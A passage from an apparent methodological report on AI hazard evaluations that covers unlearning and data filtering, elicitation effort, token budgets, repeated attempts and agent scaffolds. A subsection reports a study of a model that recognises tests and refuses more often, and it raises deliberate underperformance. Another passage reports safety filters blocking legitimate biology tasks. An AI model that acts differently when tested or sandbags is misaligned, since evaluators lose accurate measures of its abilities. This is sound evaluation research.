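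Data filtering might affect stronger models more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the target subject more in larger models. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

### Outliers, leverage and influence

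An outlier is a point that lies far from the pattern of the others, which here means a model with an unusually large residual. Leverage measures how strongly a point's position on the horizontal axis allows it to pull on the regression line. For model *i* in a panel of *n* models with index values *g*, it is:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(g_i-\bar g)^2}{\sum_j (g_j-\bar g)^2}$$

Leverage doesn't depend on the hazard score. It is lowest for models of average capability and highest for the strongest and weakest. Influence is how much a result changes when the researcher removes the point. For the slope of the line, where *e* is the residual, the change is:

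$$\beta_{\text{with}}-\beta_{\text{without}} = \frac{(g_i-\bar g)\,e_i}{(1-\ell_i)\sum_j (g_j-\bar g)^2}$$

A point has much influence on the slope only if it has both a large residual and a capability index far from the average. In the invented panel of eight models, suppose that a developer treats the fourth model, and its hazard score drops from 50% to 27%. If the developer treats the eighth model instead, suppose that its score drops from 76% to 27%.

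| | Fourth model treated | Eighth model treated |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Leverage of the treated model | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Slope with the treated model | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Slope without it | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Its residual from a line fitted to all eight | −20.4 | −29.8 |
| Its residual from a line fitted to the other seven | −23.5 | −51.1 |

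The Spearman correlation was 1.00 before either treatment. After treatment, the fourth model dropped below three others in the hazard ranking, and the eighth dropped below seven. If the developer had instead treated the weakest model, lowering its score from 30% to 27%, the ranking would not have changed.

The last two rows matter for interpreting residuals because a treated model with high leverage pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. The eighth model lies 51 points below a line fitted to the others, but only 30 points below a line that includes it. Researchers should therefore measure a treated model's residual from a line fitted only to the untreated models.

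An unlearned model with a mid-range general capability score can greatly lower the correlation while hardly affecting the slope. In the four-model panel from the first section, replacing Yi-34B with its RMU version lowers the Pearson correlation between MMLU and WMDP biology from 0.97 to 0.29. The slope falls only from 0.71 to 0.64, because the RMU version's MMLU score is close to the panel's average. Someone who saw only the correlation would conclude that the link had almost vanished, although the other three models still follow it.

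### Never learned, suppressed or refused

A model can fall far below the line because it never learned the material, because a later treatment suppressed what it knew, or because it refused to answer. Several kinds of evidence help distinguish these causes.

| What a tester can check | Never learned | Suppressed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's account | Filtered the training data | Altered the finished model | Trained refusals or added a filter |
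| Score based on the probabilities of A to D | Low | Low | Usually unaffected |
| Written answers | Probably fluent but wrong | Sometimes garbled | A refusal or an empty response |
| The same questions with the facts supplied | Mostly right | Often still wrong | Probably still a refusal |
| Score of a helpful-only version | Still low | Still low if it received the same treatment | Much higher |

Refusal is the easiest explanation to rule out, because it can't lower a WMDP score calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to the four answer letters. A very low score calculated this way suggests that the knowledge is missing or suppressed.

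It is harder to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or merely fails to use it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr-7B's activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Accuracy on WMDP cyber fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. The weights still held everything the model had learned, yet on a plot of the two scores it would appear in almost the same place as the Zephyr model retrained with RMU.

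RMU looks more like suppression than removal. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that it lowers the model's confidence in the words it produces on the targeted topic. When Li and colleagues pressed a Yi-34B model treated with RMU to answer questions about viruses and hacking, it produced gibberish. A model that had never read about a subject would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

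*SHRED* (2026) reports that 92.9% of the correct answers to WMDP's biology questions share at least one long keyword with the documents that researchers use for unlearning, compared with only 46.1% for cyber, where many of the matches were coincidences. If most of the cyber answers don't come from those documents, a method that pushes the cyber score close to chance has probably disrupted the model's handling of the whole subject, not just erased what the documents taught it.

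Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the activations of a model treated with RMU. The classifier did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information. But later changes to an unlearned model can bring suppressed knowledge back, whereas the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues continued to lack the knowledge for much longer under similar changes. Failing to find knowledge in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that it is gone.

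A better test is to supply the facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering had left them able to read and reason about biology. After circuit breaking, the same models failed to use the answer even when the prompt contained it, because circuit breaking interfered with their handling of biology itself.

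Filtering lowered scores relatively more on the cloze version of WMDP biology, while circuit breaking lowered them more on the multiple-choice version. This may be because a filtered model can still choose among options using shortcuts that don't require the missing knowledge, whereas circuit breaking scrambles the model's activations and may disrupt those shortcuts too.

A developer's statement that it filtered the training data doesn't prove that the model never learned the excluded material. Evo 2 is a model trained on genetic sequences, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that Evo 2's activations still carried about as much information for predicting the properties of these viruses as those of a model without the filter. This shows that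 a model can pick up some of an excluded subject from related data. The predictions were poor in absolute terms, with a correlation of around 0.2, so they aren't evidence of a dangerous ability.

### Damage to harmless biology

If unlearning or data filtering also removes harmless knowledge, it lowers the general index as well as the hazard score. RMU, an unlearning method, removed harmless knowledge in the subjects closest to its targets.

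| Part of MMLU | Yi-34B, before → after (%) | Mixtral-8x7B, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Unlearning removed all of Yi-34B's measurable knowledge of introductory virology, partly because of the ordinary text used in the training. Li and colleagues chose general Wikipedia articles because harmless texts on biology and computing retaught the model some of the hazardous material, so nothing in the training preserved its knowledge of harmless virology.

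Unlearning's side effects are worst in subjects closely related to the one removed. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, and the model's jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. When they removed economics, its econometrics score fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

Even large losses like these barely change a broad index. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, Yi-34B's losses in virology and computer security would lower its average by about 1.3 points. Its actual MMLU score fell by 2.0 points. On the regression line, that lowers the predicted hazard score by about 1.4 points, whereas the actual hazard score fell by 44.6, so the leftward shift can be ignored here. The shift would matter for an index made up of a few science tests. If virology supplied a quarter of the index, Yi-34B would lose almost 9 index points,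 and part of the treatment's effect would look like lower general capability.

Filtering seems to harm general capability less than unlearning does. O'Brien and colleagues report only minor effects on general tests, including high-school and college biology. However, they excluded virology and medical genetics, where the risk of harm is greatest, because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. The result supports the view that a filtered model can keep its general biology knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model would still be useful to a virologist. There is less evidence on chemistry, since neither group tried to remove chemistry knowledge.

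### Filtered models already in use

Treated models now exist outside research. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues list Meta and Anthropic among the other developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content.

None of these disclosures shows where the model would have fallen on a plot of hazard score against general capability without the filter. EleutherAI's summary of its *Deep Ignorance* project notes that developers had not published how they filtered, how much data they removed or how much filtering changed the model's abilities. A researcher could test gpt-oss on WMDP and calculate its residual, but the residual would combine the filter's effect with everything else that makes the model unusual. Separating them would require an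 otherwise identical model trained without the filter. The Deep Ignorance models have such a counterpart, which makes them the clearest public case, but they are far less capable than frontier models.

Developers can produce this evidence privately. Anthropic has trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and the other on data filtered to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its most accurate classifier for finding that text scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Anthropic used a smaller one that scored 0.94. The smaller classifier still makes some mistakes, so some hazardous text probably gets through.

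Developers of biological models have filtered training data more openly. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2 excludes viral genomes. But these models process biological sequences rather than English questions, so they have no MMLU score and cannot be included in the usual plot of hazard scores against general capability.

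If most recent models have had some hazardous text removed from their training data without disclosure, the "untreated" trend already includes the effect of filtering. A filter that lowered every model's score by the same proportion would flatten the slope, as an equal refusal rate would, without making any single model an outlier.

### When to keep a treated model

Whether a treated model belongs in the panel depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

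A forecast of how hazardous and general ability rise together under ordinary training can exclude treated models. In the invented panel, a model with an index of 8 would score 76% without treatment. A line through the seven untreated models gives 78%, while a line that includes the treated eighth model gives 57%. The researcher has to state that the forecast assumes no treatment, because if developers keep filtering their best models, 78% will be far above what those models actually score.

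Researchers should use developers' records of unlearning and data filtering to decide which models to exclude, and they should do this before looking at the hazard scores. Dropping models because they fall far below the regression line would make almost any correlation look stronger. It could also remove models that are weak at biology because their developers trained them mainly on code. Those models should stay in, because their weakness is an ordinary result of training.

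A correlation meant to describe the models that exist has to include the treated ones, because leaving them out describes a different population. The fair way to report it is to mark the treated models on the plot and give the correlation with and without them. For the panel with a treated eighth model, the correlation is 0.33 with that model and 1.00 without it, and neither number is much use alone. Researchers should also avoid counting every experimental variant, since the 18 models in the Deep Ignorance set share one design.

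Testing whether hazardous and general ability can be separated requires unlearned and data-filtered models. Excluding them would remove the only models whose developers tried to separate the two, so a correlation among the remaining models would not show that separation is impossible. Correlation is the wrong statistic for this question even when they are included. Comparing each one with an otherwise identical untreated model directly measures how much hazardous knowledge the treatment removed and how much general ability was lost.

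The Deep Ignorance results are good evidence that a small model can lack most of the tested hazardous biology knowledge and keep its general scores. RMU is weaker evidence, because it probably left the knowledge in the model. It shows that a developer can lower a model's hazard score while largely preserving its general score. That may be enough for a model the public can reach only through the developer's own service, but it isn't enough for an open-weight model, which anyone can alter.

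Two serious objections limit how far the result extends, but neither is a reason to drop the treated models from the test. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from the general science it has kept, and no published pair of frontier models tests this. A filtered model can also use hazardous information it is given, so a low score on recalled facts may overstate the separation between hazardous and general capability when the model can search the web.

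A researcher can't correct the score of a model such as gpt-oss, whose developer has confirmed filtering its training data but hasn't measured the effect. Instead, the researcher should run the analysis twice, once with the model grouped among the untreated models and once without it. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the size of the filtering's effect, which only the developer can supply.

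## Unequal effort in drawing out a model's ability

Even a model with no filters and no gaps in its training can score poorly if the tester asks badly or stops too soon. Elicitation, the drawing out of a model's best performance, takes several forms. The cheapest is to reword the prompt or add worked examples. The tester can also allow several attempts at each task, more reasoning before each answer, or a larger token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during an attempt. Fine-tuning goes further, by training the model on similar tasks. Specialists can also spend days reading failed attempts and fixing whatever went wrong. (Better tools and agent software raise scores too.)

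Each of these takes money or time, so testers rarely put the same effort into every model. The difference causes a systematic error in the plot.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of tokens or made a slip that it would avoid on a second attempt. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on ability:

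$$h_i = c_i - u_i$$

Here *c* is the highest score any amount of elicitation would reach, and *u* is the shortfall left by the tester's actual effort. Nobody can observe *u* directly, so a tester can only add effort and see whether the score goes up.

The lower-bound argument assumes that successes reflect ability. But a model can also succeed by guessing or by remembering a published solution, and repeated attempts make a lucky guess more likely. On a question with four options, at least one of ten independent random guesses is right 94% of the time. The argument is therefore much safer for hacking tasks, where luck rarely produces a working attack, than for multiple-choice questions.

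The shortfall also differs between models, because some can use the extra effort better than others. A model that keeps repeating a failed plan, for example, won't score higher with another ten million tokens.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how larger budgets affect success on their private hacking tasks, using models released through November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of an attempt so the model could keep working. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models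 gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the model's contribution from the software's. But the models ran in the same type of software, so the newer models' larger gains probably come from the models themselves.

A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, converts these success rates into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than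 30 million tokens.

AISI also found that frontier horizons for models released over the past year rose about 60% more steeply with the larger budget. A forecast based on the smaller budget would start too low and grow too slowly.

Extra tokens may help models more with hacking than with most other tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of the usual token range.

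| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
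| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence of how much budget matters, since their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench provides stronger evidence, because a budget about 600 times larger changed its scores almost not at all. On AISI's short hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The same increase in budget could therefore raise a cyber score substantially without changing the score on a medical benchmark in the general capability index.

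There is also evidence that larger token budgets don't always help with hacking. Government institutes from several countries ran two unnamed open models ten times on each task in Cybench and InterCode, two sets of hacking challenges. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but that doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate because it kept returning to plans that had already failed. The other model usually gave up long before the limit.

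This is consistent with AISI's results if only some models can use a long attempt well. But hitting the limit is poor evidence that a model has hidden ability, so the tester has to raise the limit to find out.

Budgets can also affect which of two models looks stronger. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) limited spending to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, then rescored DeepSeek v4 Flash's attempts as if they had stopped at $0.80. DeepSeek solved 86.4% of challenges within $2.10 and 76.1% within $0.80, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% within $2.10. DeepSeek therefore leads by 10 points when both models have the $2.10 cap, but the two look level if only DeepSeek is held to $0.80. GPT-5.5, which scored 94.1%, would have lost little under the lower cap because it solved most challenges cheaply.

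### One attempt and ten attempts

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97. One-try and ten-try scores therefore can't be plotted on the same axis, because two identical models could appear 67 points apart.

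A researcher cannot calculate a model's ten-attempt score from its average benchmark score on one attempt. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 30% whether it gets one attempt at each task or ten. But an average of 30% on one attempt is compatible with anything from 30% to 97% on ten, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks.

Real models fall between these two cases. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned for hacking solved 7.7% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench on one attempt and 9.6% within two. If every challenge had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 14.8% within two attempts. On InterCode, Seah and colleagues found that, over ten attempts per task, one model had both successes and failures on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%.

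Scoring methods can differ even within one report. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on safety tests of an open-weight coding model called CWM, counts a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, but averages biology scores. Both choices are sensible, because an attacker can try ten times and will know when an attack has worked, while someone with ten different answers to a virology question may not know which to believe. But Meta's figure of 25.0% for CWM on Cybench comes from ten attempts of up to 15 minutes each, so it shouldn't be plotted with the percentages from Kassianik and colleagues, which are averages over three runs.

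*CT0* (2026), a paper by the makers of a cybersecurity model, makes the same objection to mixing best-of-several scores with one-try scores under a fixed budget. It accepts best-of-several scores as "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance". More effort could raise these scores further, so they are upper bounds only relative to the one-try score.

Extra attempts and larger token budgets tend to help different models. McFadyen and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed and compared one long attempt with ten short ones. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted a conversation as a success if it scored above a cut-off. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On all five, it was generally smaller for newer models, which already got more out of a single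 attempt. With six models per benchmark, this is only a tendency, but it suggests that a panel of models will show a flatter trend when tested with many attempts and a steeper one when tested with long attempts.

The same experiments show how much a tester can help a model by accident. Models could resubmit answers, and any correct submission counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where the target responds, but for a biology question it is mostly an artefact of the test, and a score obtained with it may overstate what a user could get from the model.

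### Prompts and fine-tuning

Changing the system prompt had modest effects in recent tests. Meta tried six system prompts on CWM, including one that described a panel of three experts and one that told the model to take a deep breath. Scores ranged from 20.2% to 24.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 28.9% to 34.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The shortest prompts did best, and Meta used no system prompt for the published text-only biology results. CWM's published virology score has a margin of error of 6.2 points, so much of the variation between prompts could be noise.

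Seah and colleagues found that prompts had no significant overall effect on scores, though more elaborate prompts tended to lower them. Adding a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step lowered one model's InterCode score from 56.5% to 50.8%. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the other model's average score by 39%.

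The prompt can still affect how models compare. In Li and Ni's experiment, adding two examples to the prompt changed which of two small models did better. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so using the same wording for every model may understate their abilities by different amounts.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score far more than a second attempt does. In *Cyber-Zero*, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's first-attempt score from 2.0% to 7.7%, while a second attempt without fine-tuning added only one point. It is hard to know whether fine-tuning drew out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Either way, the result is relevant to open-weight models, which an attacker could train in the same way. Meta left such fine-tuning out of its tests of CWM because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption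 is questionable for a model that anyone can download, and leaving out fine-tuning makes CWM's scores a looser lower bound on its ability.

### What unequal effort does to the slope

This example reuses the invented panel of eight models and treats its true accuracies, from 30% to 76%, as the scores that full effort would reach. We assume that a small budget leaves the weakest model's score unchanged and lowers each stronger model's score by three points more than the one before it, so the strongest loses 21 points.

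| Effort | Slope (points per index unit) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort on the hazard test and the general benchmarks | 6.7 | 0.998 |
| The same small budget for every model on the hazard test | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| The same, but full effort on the strongest model | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Full effort on the hazard test, a small budget on the general benchmarks | 9.0 | 0.998 |

The models keep the same order in every row, so the Spearman correlation is always 1.00. But the slope more than doubles between the second row and the fourth.

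Equal effort flattens the slope in this example because the strongest models would gain the most from a larger budget. AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests that this happens in practice.

In the third row, a developer has tested its own new model thoroughly and its competitors' models quickly. The developer's model, the strongest of the eight, scores 76%, which is 19 points above a line fitted to the other seven models' small-budget scores. It would have scored 55% under the same conditions as the rest, so the extra testing effort creates what looks like a sudden jump in dangerous ability. If the developer's own model is instead the fourth one, full effort raises its score from 41% to 50%, past the fifth and sixth, and lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.93. Meta's effort was also unequal when it tested CWM. It published results for its six prompts only for CWM, and ran the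 comparison models with settings that their developers recommended or used. That is a cautious choice in a safety report, since it can only make Meta's own model look more dangerous.

The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the small budget on the general benchmarks shrinks the gaps between models by a quarter. The points move closer together horizontally while the hazard scores stay the same, so the line becomes steeper. This could easily happen when a developer uses a large budget on hacking tests but takes general scores from a leaderboard with ordinary settings. If only one developer does this, its models will lie above the line, as Company A's did when it was the only developer to publish helpful-only scores.

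### Models that recognise a test

Some of the shortfall may come from the model's reaction to being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to make it mention a test, ran each one 500 times, and had another model classify the reasoning.

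| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of responses (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| A test of its safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0 | 77.2 |

When the model identified a request as a capability test, it refused about 8 percentage points more often than when it mentioned no test. The difference is about 10 points if each request counts equally. Zhuang and Aranguri warn that this link is only a correlation, because recognition was more common on some requests than others. An especially alarming request, for example, might lead the model both to suspect a test and to refuse. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction of that effect, so it remains unclear whether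 recognising a capability test makes a model more likely to refuse.

The study covers one model and a deliberately unusual set of requests, so testers can't use its percentages to correct hazard scores from other evaluations. But it is a reason to record signs that a model recognises a test, as well as refusals, especially if stronger models recognise tests more often. A model might also underperform on purpose without refusing, and giving it more attempts would not necessarily reveal this.

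### A fixed budget or the best effort for each model

A correlation depends on comparing models with one another, so a fixed budget suits it. AISI defends its cap of 2.5 million tokens on these grounds. It acknowledges that the cap and its simple agent software understate what models can do, but without the cap, success rates on its short tasks would be too high to calculate time horizons.

Best-effort testing suits a decision about one model, such as whether to release it, because a determined attacker won't stop at the tester's budget. Even then, the result may be a lower bound. On AISI's simulated networks, for example, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores at small budgets are still useful because they show what an attacker with little money could do.

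The main weakness of a fixed budget is that evaluators have to choose what to fix. Under a $2.10 limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash made an average of 145 tool calls per challenge and Claude Opus 4.8 made only 24, partly because the models differ in price and in how they work. Fixing tokens or time instead would each give a different comparison. A dollar limit makes the most sense for estimating what an attacker could afford, but a token limit is better for tracking models over several years because prices change.

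Best effort can overstate a model's ability, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. A tester who tries six prompts should choose the best prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. Otherwise, a model tested with more prompts has an advantage even if none of them helped.

A researcher can avoid choosing a single budget by running each model once with a large budget and rescoring the same attempts at smaller limits, as Seah et al. and Kassianik et al. did. The researcher can then report the correlation and slope at each limit. McFadyen et al. similarly recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Rescoring only approximates running a model at a smaller limit, because a model told it had fewer tokens might work differently, but it requires no further runs.

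The initial runs would cost roughly $3,600 per model, or $89,000 for a panel of 25, assuming five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks and AISI's average of about $10 per attempt. Researchers who can't afford this should use the largest budget they can give every model in the panel, and check whether the scores of a few of the strongest models are still rising at that limit. They can put developers' best-effort scores on the same plot with a different marker, but should leave them out of the fitted line.

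## Differences in the agent software around the model

Many hazard tests now give a model a task, such as breaking into a server, and let it work for minutes or hours. A language model only produces text, so software called a scaffold turns that text into actions and feeds back the results. Two testers who use the same model, tasks and token budget can get very different scores if their scaffolds differ.

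### One turn of an agent task

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task. Suppose it has to identify a virus from a file of genetic sequences. At the start of each turn, the scaffold, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from the task, the tool descriptions and as much of the earlier work as will fit. The model replies with a request, such as a command to compare the sequences with a database. The scaffold checks the request's format, runs the command and stores the output for the next turn. If the stored history grows too long, the scaffold summarises it or drops the oldest part. The run ends when the model submits an answer or when the scaffold stops it under a limit or error rule.

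Any of these steps can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of five models working in several scaffolds. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with a required field missing. On one task, Kimi had completed its design, but OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. A leaner scaffold, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished.

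Much of a scaffold's effect may come from whether a run produces an answer at all. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on medical tasks. Two of its task sets, on clinical calculations and patient-record searches, allowed ten comparisons between scaffolds. In eight of these, scores on the questions answered in every scaffold differed by 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. Testers should therefore count missing answers separately, as they should refusals.

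### Rankings that change with the scaffold

*Finding the Right Fit* gives the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each model solved in four scaffolds:

| Model | OpenHands (%) | DeepSeek Harness (%) | PI (%) | openJiuwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
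| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30 in PI. Each score comes from one run per task. The 8-point lead amounts to five tasks and is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. The 38-point change in the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance. A score like Claude Opus 5's 57.1% in OpenHands therefore measures the model and the agent software together.

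The scaffold can also change the correlation between two benchmarks. For the same five models, rankings on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general tasks in a computer terminal, correlate at 0.82 in openJiuwen, 0.80 in OpenHands, 0.70 in DeepSeek Harness and 0.30 in PI. With five models, a few close scores changing places can produce differences this large, so these correlations don't show how large the effect would be with more models. But a researcher who used only one scaffold would not have seen that the correlation varied.

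### Refusals in pathogen surveillance

A scaffold can change both how well a model performs and how often it refuses. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts et al., 2026) contains 100 tasks based on the work of public-health laboratories. In each task, the agent receives sequencing data stripped of identifying names and must find, for example, which pathogens are in a sample, whether they resist antibiotics or whether someone has engineered them. The tasks are defensive, so a high score does not itself measure hazard, but they share much of their vocabulary with hazardous biology, and safeguards react to that vocabulary.

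The study covered ten models in 16 pairings of model and scaffold, with three runs of every task. The best pairings got about half of the answered tasks right. The two OpenAI models refused 27% to 29% of the tasks in PI, but 8% to 9% of the same tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold.

Bhasin and colleagues leave refused attempts out of their scores, so the scores don't show this difference. Suppose a model gets half of its answered tasks right in both scaffolds. If a tester counted refusals as wrong, the model would score about 36% in PI and 46% in Codex, and would appear to gain 10 points of biological skill from a change of software.

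The study doesn't establish why the refusals fell. In a separate test, LatchBio, the company behind the study, found that most refusals came from filters in the developer's interface. These filters blocked 40% of legitimate tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4% after reasoning about them. The filters process whatever text the scaffold sends, so differently worded instructions or tool descriptions might trigger them more often. OpenAI might also treat requests from its own product differently. In either case, using a refusal rate from another scaffold is as risky as using one from another test.

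### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Scaffolds cause the same problem on the general capability axis. ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, reports two sets of results for the model, one for each of two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

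| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best score is 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other. At equal effort, the gap between scaffolds ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 points at the low setting, so there is no fixed scaffold effect to subtract, even for a single model.

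Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped old moves once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's point that memory matters a lot on this test.

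Mixing the two scaffolds exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from the other one. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is still very large, but it is 55 points rather than 92.

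Averaging benchmarks into an index would reduce the error but not remove it. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of ten equally weighted benchmarks, replacing Astra's score of 62.7% with 99.9% would raise its index by 3.7 points. At a regression slope of 0.7, that would lower its residual by 2.6 points, even though nobody had retested it for hazards.

### Why one correction factor won't work

If a scaffold always added or removed the same number of points, researchers could simply subtract the difference. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, offers the largest test of whether they can. He registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, then scored 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

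- ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the answer.
- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the replies.

On average across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered safety scores by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered them by 7.3. But map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and raised them by 8.4 points on a test of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the average score barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

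Adding the average loss of 7.3 points back to the map-reduce scores on the sycophancy test would leave Opus 9.5 points below its direct score and Llama 4 about 26 points above its direct score. The five models' direct and map-reduce rankings on this test correlate at only 0.5.

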